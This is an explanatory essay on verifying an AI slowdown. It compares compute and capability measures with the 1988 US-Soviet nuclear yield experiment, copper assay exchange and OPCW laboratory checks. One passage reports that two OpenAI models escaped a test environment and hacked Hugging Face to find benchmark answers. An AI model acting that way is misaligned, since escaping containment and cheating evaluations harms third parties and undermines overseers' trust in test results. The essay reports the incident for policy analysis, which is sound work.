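# Can rival AI developers accept a jointly commissioned, independently verified measurement of compute or capability?

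## What rival developers would have to agree to measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States, and several Chinese developers. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and that the whole industry would have to slow down together. An agreement to do so has to limit something, and somebody has to measure it. Companies, and perhaps governments, must then accept the result even though they could lose money or strategic advantage because of it.

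In a jointly commissioned measurement, parties with opposed interests in the result agree in advance on the method, the measuring team and the funding. Arms-control negotiators, metal traders, scientists and computer makers have all tried some version of this. For AI developers, the difficulty starts earlier, with agreeing on what to measure.

### Compute and capability

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first of two main stages in making the model, developers adjust those numbers to make the network better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of this stage. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next, so lower is better. Engineers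 also call it log-perplexity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed it as a possible common measure.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This stage can considerably change what a model can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that his company now writes explicit "safety cases" before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise capability meaningfully (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

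Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two non-integer numbers. The rules for what to include in the total are more complicated than this definition. Inside a company, managers usually divide up computing power in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A compute allocation disclosure is a company's report of how it splits its computing power among research, safety work and serving customers.

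Compute appeals to advocates of limits because it is physical. Chips sit in buildings and draw electricity, which leaves evidence outside the company's records, and an inspector can in principle count operations before a model exists. But compute is an input. Training methods improve, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and a cap that looked strict when the parties signed it can become loose without anyone cheating.

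Capability is closer than compute to what people worry about. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. One well-known measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, put the company's model at about four minutes in March 2024 and at 12 hours two years later. For a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the nonprofit evaluator METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. That is a problem for enforcing a capability limit, since the limit may well be higher than the tasks can measure.

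Test scores also depend on how much effort the tester puts into prompts, tools and further training to make a model show its full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and a developer that wants a low score can simply do less of it. A developer that wants a high score has an incentive to let test questions into the training data. Evaluators guard against this with a held-out dataset, which is test material kept out of training.

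Either compute or capability can have a threshold, an agreed value above which an obligation or limit applies. Choosing the value is a political matter, but whatever value they choose, the parties have to trust the measurement.

### Why a rival doubts a self-reported number

A developer benefits from appearing far ahead to investors, but not to a regulator enforcing a cap. Even a proposal to measure can look self-serving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the most prominent call for a slowdown, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Because a limit on everyone's pace tends to preserve the existing ranking, competitors can suspect self-interest whether or not Amodei is sincere, and his sincerity would not make his numbers any easier to check.

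The data are also secret, because training logs, chip inventories and test results reveal how a company works and no company wants to give them to a competitor. Competitors therefore cannot verify a company's claims. Verification here means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant could not easily have falsified, and a log file that the company writes and keeps on its own machines does not meet that standard.

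A developer's choice of definition can also mislead, even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's June report was candid about this problem in measuring how much AI had sped up the company's own work. Counting lines of code, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain and thought the poll somewhat high too. The report also uses two baselines for the eightfold figure, 2021–2025 in its introduction and 2024 alone in its main text. If a treaty barred AI from multiplying a company's research output by more than five, Anthropic would be in breach by the code count but in compliance by the poll.

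Outsiders help with some of this. A third-party evaluator tests models, and a third-party auditor checks a company's records and claims. But if the company chooses the outsider, pays them and decides what they can examine, a rival has reason to distrust the outsider as well as the company.

### Accuracy and acceptance

Acceptance means that a party treats a result as settled and acts on it even when the result goes against it. It comes in three steps:

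1. **Agreeing to the method beforehand.** The parties fix the quantity, the procedure, the team and the threshold while none of them knows who will come out badly.
2. **Treating the result as true.** Once the number arrives, the loser stops disputing it.
3. **Acting on it when it hurts.** The loser delays the release, halts the training run or gives up whatever else the agreement demands.

A developer can accept one step of the process and refuse the next. It may agree to a method but allege serious faults in the measurement team on the day the result is released, or it may accept the result and continue training anyway.

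Rivals may reject an accurate measurement and accept a less accurate one, as a hypothetical case illustrates. Two companies, North and South, promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. North hires a laboratory, which measures South's latest run at 1.2 × 10²⁷, correct to within one percent. South objects that North chose and paid the laboratory, and keeps training. In a second version, the companies choose the laboratory together. They set a tolerance of 10 percent, within which they treat two measurements as equal, and name an umpire, a third measurer whose result settles any larger difference. The laboratory uses a cruder method and gets 1.15 × 10²⁷, while South's own count is 0.95 × 10²⁷. The difference exceeds the tolerance, so the umpire measures the run and gets 1.12 × 10²⁷. South accepts this result and stops training, although the figure is about 7 percent too low and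 therefore less accurate than the one it rejected in the first version.

Accuracy still matters, because two companies could agree on a measurement that fails to detect a dangerous model, which would leave the public no safer.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In a little over three months, major AI developers removed a long-standing objection to measuring a slowdown, which was that none of them wanted one. On June 4 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause development, citing the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's call was conditional on the leading laboratories taking part and on a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. The following week OpenAI proposed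 an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The model under test may itself corrupt a capability evaluation, even if its developer is honest. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

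A week after that disclosure, on July 28, employees of the competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 names, and it had 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

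The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and they did not name a quantity to limit or a body to measure it. Nolan reported that, according to experts, the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

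In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He said a commercial "race to the bottom" made slowing down difficult, and he also feared that holding back would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and a White House accord later endorsed it for the industry.

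Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). According to Kanchwala, Altman acknowledged in a longer post that weekend that pacing has a downside, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic was notable given their history. In *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Ough (2026) recalled that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. Ough also noted that safety promises in this industry do not always last, citing the "Superalignment" unit that OpenAI announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year. Financial incentives also make this promise harder to keep. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin observed that both companies were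 preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had just postponed OpenAI's offering, and that AI stocks fell after the announcements. He compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Both men insisted that pacing does not mean stopping, which makes measurement harder. An inspector can recognise a full stop by idle chips, but measuring a slowdown requires a unit, a baseline and a period. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei arguing that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The parties would have to define "somewhat fast" as a number before anyone could comply with it or catch a rival exceeding it.

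### Companies and states

The parties may be companies under one government, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their shared courts and legislature can compel a company to produce records and punish it for false ones. But competitors who agree to restrain their output risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei expected some useful forms of coordination to need government support. Altman thought companies could begin earning public confidence without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

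The parties may also be states, above all the United States and China. No court has authority over both, each controls access to its own territory, and the measurement matters for military power as well as profit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Amodei drew a comparison with the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government that doubts a count of FLOP or a test score has no comparable object to inspect.

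## The nuclear explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union measured together

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the bomb and the surrounding rock hundreds of metres down, so inspectors have nothing to count and must estimate the yield, the energy released, from its effects on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about such estimates for more than a decade. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. The experiment comes close to meeting the full definition of a jointly commissioned measurement, because the two countries fixed the methods and the teams' access beforehand in a 105-page agreement.

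### The charge of Soviet cheating

In July 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton was originally the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and both countries later used the figure of 10¹² calories, which still left some room for disagreement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, noted that only energy released promptly counts towards the yield, and that there was no generally accepted definition of "prompt".

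Both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. Over the next few years the largest Soviet tests seemed to grow. Their seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the waves an explosion sends through the Earth, rose from 5.8 to 6.2. At the American test site in Nevada, a magnitude of 6.2 would have meant a yield of more than 600 kilotons. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

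American analysts were estimating these yields from P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. They worked in three steps:

1. At each recording station, far outside the Soviet Union, they measured the largest P wave in the first few seconds. They needed its amplitude A, in nanometres of ground motion, and its period T, in seconds.
2. They calculated the magnitude m = log₁₀(A/T) + B, where B corrects for distance, and averaged the results from many stations.
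3. They converted the average into a yield with a calibration curve, a line fitted to explosions whose yields they already knew.

The third step introduced an error because the known explosions were mostly American ones in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger signal than an American one of the same yield, so estimates of Soviet yields based on the Nevada curve were too high.

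To remove this bias, an analyst subtracts a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the curve. The size of the correction matters enormously because the scale is logarithmic. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave the high-yield part of the Nevada curve as log₁₀(yield) = 1.25m − 4.95. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, it gives the following yields:

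| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh had several independent reasons for the larger correction. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as the Rayleigh waves did, and a correction of about 0.45 made the two agree for the Semipalatinsk tests. P-wave arrival times also gave 0.45. Intelligence estimates of Soviet warheads supported a larger correction for the other Soviet test site, Novaya Zemlya. With a correction of 0.2, five large tests there before 1976 had estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, but the Soviet Union had no known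 warhead of that size.

Evernden was not neutral, since he had helped discover the bias in the early 1970s and the government had refused to accept his findings. But the Office of Technology Assessment largely supported his conclusions. Panels of seismologists had repeatedly advised the government to raise its correction, and it had done so several times. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same method put roughly as many American tests above it. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues, using a correction of 0.35 and their own calibration, estimated that the six largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons.

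### A cable beside the bomb

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a different method, which required inspectors at the test site. Its name was CORRTEX, and it measured how fast the shock wave moved through the rock close to the bomb. The physicist Frederick Lamb described the procedure in detail. In outline, following Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, it goes like this:

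1. A crew drills a second hole, the satellite hole, next to the one that holds the bomb. They lower an electrical cable into it, slightly deeper than the bomb, which for a 150-kiloton test means about 650 metres down. The bottom of the hole has to be within about 10 metres of the bomb.
2. The bomb explodes, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards. A recorder at the surface sends pulses down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse bounces back from the crushed end, and its travel time gives the length of cable that is left.
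3. The analyst converts the lengths into the radius R of the shock wave at each moment. If the cable hangs d metres to one side of the bomb, then R = √(d² + (L₀ − L)²). Here L is the remaining length and L₀ is the length down to the point where the shock wave first struck.
4. The analyst finds the yield W that best fits the measurements, using the formula R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t/W^(1/3))^0.475, with R in metres, W in kilotons and t in milliseconds.

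In this formula, the shock wave's radius at any given moment grows only as W to the power 0.175, so doubling the yield increases the radius by just 13 percent. Small errors in distance therefore become large errors in yield. Lamb calculated that, for a test near the limit, misplacing the crushed point by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the crew has to survey both holes carefully.

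Supporters of CORRTEX told Congress that it was a "direct" measurement and free of bias, but Lamb disagreed on both points. The cable, like a distant seismometer, picks up a signal that has travelled through rock, and the formula was fitted to data from explosions in a few rock types, nearly all at the Nevada site. American scientists had made about 100 CORRTEX measurements with the cable in the bomb's own hole, but only a few with it in a satellite hole, and none at a Soviet site.

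Both sides stated accuracy as an uncertainty factor, F. An F of 2 means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. The State Department put F at 2 for the seismic method and 1.3 for CORRTEX at the main Soviet site. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, however, up-to-date seismic methods could already achieve 1.5 to 1.6, and could match CORRTEX's 1.3 once somebody had calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. One or two visits to take CORRTEX measurements might therefore make further visits unnecessary.

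Accuracy explains only part of the disagreement. The Soviet government also objected that CORRTEX would let Americans spy on its weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported in December 1987. The worry was reasonable, because inspectors would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test, and their cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that reveals details of the bomb's design. American engineers designed the CORRTEX recorder not to capture this information. Proposals to check AI computation between states raise a similar worry about what inspectors would learn.

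Each government also backed the method that suited its existing policy on testing. Moscow wanted to ban all tests, and only seismic stations could help enforce that, because a CORRTEX cable works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets inspectors in. The Reagan administration, which backed CORRTEX, regarded a total ban as a distant goal and wanted to keep testing. Lamb warned that making CORRTEX the accepted standard of proof could prevent any reduction in the yield limit, because it worked poorly for small explosions.

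### How measurement error turns into false accusations

Both governments had reason to care about F, because it determines how often a country that obeys the limit appears to break it. Let Y be the true yield and L the limit, and suppose that the natural logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution centred on ln Y. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation here is ln F / 1.96. The chance that the estimate comes out above the limit is then

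P = 1 − Φ(1.96 × ln(L/Y) / ln F)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the centre.

Take a test of 120 kilotons under the limit of 150. The natural logarithm of 150/120 is 0.223. When F is 2, the limit lies 0.63 standard deviations above the true value, and the chance of a false accusation is about 26 percent. When F is 1.3, the limit lies 1.67 standard deviations above it and the chance falls to about 5 percent. The same formula gives the chance of missing a real violation:

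| | F = 2 | F = 1.5 | F = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal 120-kiloton test appears illegal | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| A legal 150-kiloton test appears illegal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An illegal 200-kiloton test appears legal | 21% | 8% | 2% |

Better instruments don't change the middle row, because a country that tests exactly at the limit will appear to break it half the time, however good the measurement is. Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment both made this point about the Soviet tests, several of which were probably very close to 150 kilotons.

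Repeated tests increase the risk that an honest country appears to have broken the limit. If it conducts ten 120-kiloton tests with independent errors, the chance that at least one appears illegal is about 39 percent when F is 1.3 and 95 percent when F is 2. A sensible accuser would therefore look at the whole series, and statisticians who did so concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Repeated tests also make cheating harder to hide. When F is 2, a single 300-kiloton test has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing legal, but the chance that two such tests both appear legal is only 1 in 1,600.

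All of this assumes that the estimates centre on the true yield, but for years the American ones did not. Suppose the right correction for Semipalatinsk was 0.45 and the government used 0.2. On the Nevada curve, the missing 0.25 doubles every estimate, so a legal test of 120 kilotons would be estimated at about 246. If F is 2, the chance of a false accusation rises to 92 percent. If F is 1.3, it is above 99.9 percent, because a more precise instrument with the same bias clusters its readings more tightly around the wrong number. Correcting the bias was therefore more urgent than reducing the scatter, and it required measuring an explosion at the Soviet site.

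### The scientists' stations of 1986

A private group arranged joint monitoring before the two governments did. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the main test site in each country, staff them jointly with American and Soviet scientists, and publish the data. At the time, the Soviet Union had stopped its nuclear tests and was urging the United States to do the same.

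The stations soon produced useful data. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size near its test site so the scientists could calibrate their instruments. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of only 0.01 kilotons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

This was also a jointly commissioned measurement, and the scientists arranged it without waiting for a treaty. It put American seismologists near the Soviet site more than two years before the official experiment. But the American government had not commissioned the work and had no obligation to accept its results, and it kept demanding CORRTEX.

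### One explosion at each site

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let American scientists measure Soviet tests with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, if Soviet scientists could do the same in Nevada. In December the two foreign ministers signed an agreement to hold such experiments, using explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. Twenty experts from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, and the governments signed the detailed terms at the Moscow summit in May.

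Each side could use both methods on both explosions. Its scientists could place cables in the satellite hole and in the emplacement hole, which held the bomb, and could use recordings from each country's five designated seismic stations. In June each government gave the other seismic records, geological information and yield estimates for five of its past tests.

The negotiators also had to decide what would count as the true yield. The Soviet Union had originally suggested that each country supply the bomb for the explosion at the other's site. The visitors would then have known from the design roughly what yield to expect, and could have judged both methods against it. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb, so the visitors had no independent figure. The two sides therefore agreed that, for the experiment, they would accept the reading from the cable in the emplacement hole as the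 yield. This was practical, but it made one of the methods being tested the standard for judging both.

The Americans exploded the first bomb, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on August 17, with Soviet witnesses present. They expected a yield of about 140 kilotons, and according to press reports that Lamb cites, the US seismic network confirmed it. But the two American readings from the cables, the method Washington preferred, were slightly above 150 kilotons and slightly above 160, both over the treaty limit of 150.

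Lamb put the chance of two such readings at about 1 in 300, assuming the true yield was 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to settle the matter with a third method, radiochemistry, which estimates the yield from nuclear debris and has an uncertainty of about 10 percent. This resembles using an umpire, except that the Americans made the decision alone and only after seeing the earlier readings.

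The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on September 14, with American cables in both holes. Seismologists estimated its yield at 113 kilotons, which agreed with the on-site measurement. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment*, reported a separate estimate of 118 kilotons from four stations within 750 kilometres. They used another type of wave, Lg, which also avoids most of the hot rock under Nevada. Their Nevada calibration gave a sensible answer for a Soviet test. The US government chose not to collect seismic data at such close range, a decision Lamb attributed to its strong advocacy of CORRTEX.

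More Soviet data followed in 1989, when Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov published details of past tests, including some yields, in *Characteristics of 96 underground nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk proving ground*. Ringdal (1989) compared those yields with Norwegian seismic records. Sykes took explosions around the world with announced yields, adjusted their magnitudes to one part of the Soviet site, and obtained the calibration curve m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀(yield) for it. On that curve, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to 150 kilotons, so the tests that would have been four times over the limit in Nevada were at the limit in Kazakhstan. Analysts could also check the curve against one Soviet explosion that Americans had measured themselves.

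### Ratification, and how much the measurement had to do with it

The negotiators returned to Geneva and wrote a new verification protocol for the treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the protocol provides for both seismic monitoring and shock-wave measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. The countries also exchange geological data about their test sites. The treaty was ratified on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

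Much of the evidence suggests that politics did more than the experiment to settle the technical dispute. Seismologists had identified the bias in the early 1970s, and earlier administrations had considered seismic monitoring precise enough for this treaty. The Reagan administration raised the standard, and Lamb could find no explanation of why national security required an F of 1.3. At that level, a 164-kiloton test still has a one in four chance of appearing legal, and the extra 14 kilotons would bring no obvious military advantage. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that past judgements about adequate verification had depended partly on how much officials wanted the treaty and which monitoring system they favoured.

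The American response to the results fits this view. Before the Nevada test, the White House described the experiment as a way to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Four weeks later, despite the odd readings from Kearsarge, the White House declared in a second statement, also held by the Reagan Library, that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness. Probably no reading would have changed the administration's mind.

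Participants remembered the people more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, says in *Joint Verification Experiment*, a collection by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalls the two teams building trust step by step. Both were speaking from memory about colleagues they had come to like, but neither had an obvious reason to play down the technical work.

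Still, goodwill alone could not have produced the protocol. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985, and relations had been improving for some time. Politics had made the two governments willing to settle, but the treaty remained stuck on verification. The experiment gave them terms that their weapons laboratories could accept. It showed both militaries that foreign teams could work beside a live bomb for weeks without learning its design, and it gave American seismologists a calibration point at the disputed site. It also let the governments stop arguing over which method was better, because each could now use the one it trusted. The 1987 agreement had already planned for the monitoring side to choose between CORRTEX and seismic measurement for each test.

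Neither government had to give anything up because of the results, since both explosions were meant to be legal and the agreement attached no penalty to the measurements. When the Kearsarge cables showed more than 150 kilotons, nobody treated the United States as a violator. Of the three steps of acceptance, the two sides agreed on a method beforehand and reached a common standard for the yield, but the experiment never tested whether either would act on a result that went against its interests.

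## Referee laboratories in the metals trade and chemical weapons inspection

Unlike the two governments in 1988, buyers and sellers of metal regularly lose money because of a measurement and accept it anyway. A copper mine usually sells concentrate, a powder it makes by crushing ore and removing most of the waste rock. The buyer, often a smelter, pays for the copper in the powder, so the seller gains from a high measurement of the copper content and the buyer from a low one. Smelting the whole lot would give a good measurement, but it takes far longer than either side wants to wait to settle the payment. Instead, they use laboratory tests of metal content, called assays, in a procedure known as assay exchange.

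### Settling the copper content of a shipment

Contracts differ in the details, but a typical sale goes like this:

1. A crew samples the lot. Under one contract in Law Insider's *For Quality Clause Samples*, part of an online collection of contract clauses, the crew breaks up the lumps and spreads the concentrate in a bed 30 to 40 centimetres deep. They mark a grid on it and push a spear through the full depth at 30 to 40 points, which yields about 80 kilograms.
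2. The crew divides the sample and seals the parts. A clause in Law Insider's *Weighing, Sampling and Moisture Determination* gives the seller three sealed samples and the buyer one. The buyer stores at least two more, one of them for an umpire. The seller may watch at its own expense.
3. Each side has a laboratory test its own part.
4. The two sides exchange results at the same moment. According to Datamine's *Assay Rules*, a guide to software for the trade, each party first says only that its result is ready, and they exchange the figures once both have said so.
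5. They compare the difference with the splitting limit, which is the tolerance in their contract. If the difference is within the limit, the average of the two results settles the price.
6. If the difference is larger, an umpire laboratory tests the part kept for it. Most contracts then use the middle one of the three results, according to Esbensen and Vogel, in *The Elephant in the Room*.

A contract from the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts*, sets the splitting limit for copper at 0.3 percent. If copper costs $10,000 a tonne and the smelter makes no deductions, each tenth of a percentage point of copper content in a delivery of 1,000 dry tonnes is worth $10,000.

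| | Seller's assay | Buyer's assay | Umpire's assay | Settlement | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.20 | 28.20% | 28.00% | None | 28.10%, the average | $2,810,000 |
| Difference of 0.50 | 28.50% | 28.00% | 28.15% | 28.15%, the middle result | $2,815,000 |

In the first case, each side ends up $10,000 worse off than under its own figure. In the second, the seller is $35,000 worse off and the buyer $15,000. Some contracts are harsher on the party whose result was further from the umpire's. One in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* averages the umpire's result with the nearer party's, which in the second case would give 28.075 percent and cost the seller another $7,500.

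The party whose assay is further from the umpire's normally pays the umpire's fee, and the two parties split it if their assays are equally far away. The refiner Umicore's *Guideline for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) includes this rule. It discourages exaggeration because a seller who inflates a result moves further from what the umpire will probably find. But Esbensen and Vogel put the fee at only $1,000 to $2,000 per element and consider it barely a deterrent when a slightly altered result can earn much more.

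The splitting limit is a stronger deterrent. Suppose the copper content is 28.10 percent, both laboratories measure it correctly, and the buyer reports it honestly. A seller who reports 28.30 gets the average, 28.20, and gains $10,000. A seller who reports 28.50 exceeds the limit, so the umpire measures 28.10, and the seller gains nothing and pays the fee. The largest exaggeration that avoids the umpire is 0.3 points, which is worth $15,000 to the seller.

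If the seller saw the buyer's figure first, it could add 0.3 and collect that $15,000 every time. Simultaneous exchange prevents this. It also makes smaller exaggerations risky, because if the buyer reports 0.2 too low and the seller 0.2 too high, their figures are 0.4 apart and the umpire decides. The parties can still cheat somewhat within the limit. Switzerland requires parties to report their exact results, but most countries do not.

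Using the middle result also limits how much either party can lose if the umpire makes a mistake. The settlement always lies between the two parties' own assays, so at worst, one party has to accept the other's number. This probably makes it easier for them to agree to an umpire in advance.

None of this guarantees an accurate result. Esbensen and Vogel point out that all three laboratories test parts of the same original sample, and that concentrate is never perfectly uniform. If the crew's 80 kilograms contain half a percentage point more copper than the lot as a whole, the laboratories may all agree on a figure that makes the buyer overpay by $50,000. They can also disagree simply because the crew divided the sample badly. Both work in sampling and inspection, so they have a commercial interest in the stricter sampling rules they recommend, but their logic is sound. Murray, of the refiner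 Asahi Refining Canada, observes that the parties usually negotiate the splitting limit with little thought for the accuracy their methods can achieve.

Traders seem to tolerate these errors because they want to be paid quickly and assume the errors favour each side about equally. That assumption is reasonable over hundreds of shipments, but much less so for a single measurement with severe consequences.

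### Laboratories that have to keep passing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons. Unlike metal traders, its inspectors mainly need to know whether a chemical is present. If one laboratory reports sarin and another reports none, the results cannot be averaged, so the OPCW puts most of its effort into making sure that each laboratory's results are reliable.

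The analysis starts at the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Its staff normally split each sample and send the parts to at least two designated laboratories, which are outside laboratories qualified for this work. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, each receives an authentic sample, a blank and a control in three containers, with nothing to show which is which.

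According to slides by Atas, a blank is material similar to the real sample, such as clean soil, with nothing added, while a control contains chemicals that the organisers have added. If a laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. If it misses the chemical in the control, any negative result it reports for the real sample is unreliable.

Laboratories must also pass regular proficiency tests, in which they identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Once designated, a laboratory must show its competence in a test once per calendar year, with limited exceptions (OPCW (2025)). Its grades in its last three tests must be three As, or two As and a B (OPCW (2024)). If it fails, the OPCW stops sending it authentic samples and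 can suspend it or withdraw its designation.

The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories handled which samples. This protects the laboratories from pressure but leaves member states with less to check. In 2018, after a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, pointed to signs of a second agent, BZ. He said NATO countries had it and Russia had never developed it, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*.

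The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that OPCW staff had put a chemical used to make BZ into the control sample, and that the two laboratories that received it had correctly reported the chemical. The control had worked, but Lavrov had presented its result as evidence from Salisbury. Other governments could not check his claim against the laboratories' full reports, because the OPCW withholds these to protect the laboratories' identities.

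### Syria and the sarin at Khan Shaykhun

On April 4, 2017, a chemical attack killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town outside government control. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, whose terms of reference the Syrian government had agreed to in 2014. In June the mission concluded that somebody had used the nerve agent sarin as a weapon (OPCW (2017)), but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

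The mission could not fully verify who had held its samples before it received them, a serious weakness that it admitted. Its inspectors judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they could not collect soil from the crater themselves. They received samples between one week and two months after the attack, mostly through rescue workers and medical organisations in opposition areas.

The inspectors could be sure of some samples because they had watched staff take blood from ten patients in hospitals in a neighbouring country. Seven of the ten tested positive for sarin or a similar substance. Two laboratories tested the blood and other human samples, and their results agreed. The inspectors also used DNA to check samples that others had collected. In two cases, they compared blood supplied by local medical workers with blood they had seen taken from a patient of the same name, and both pairs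 matched.

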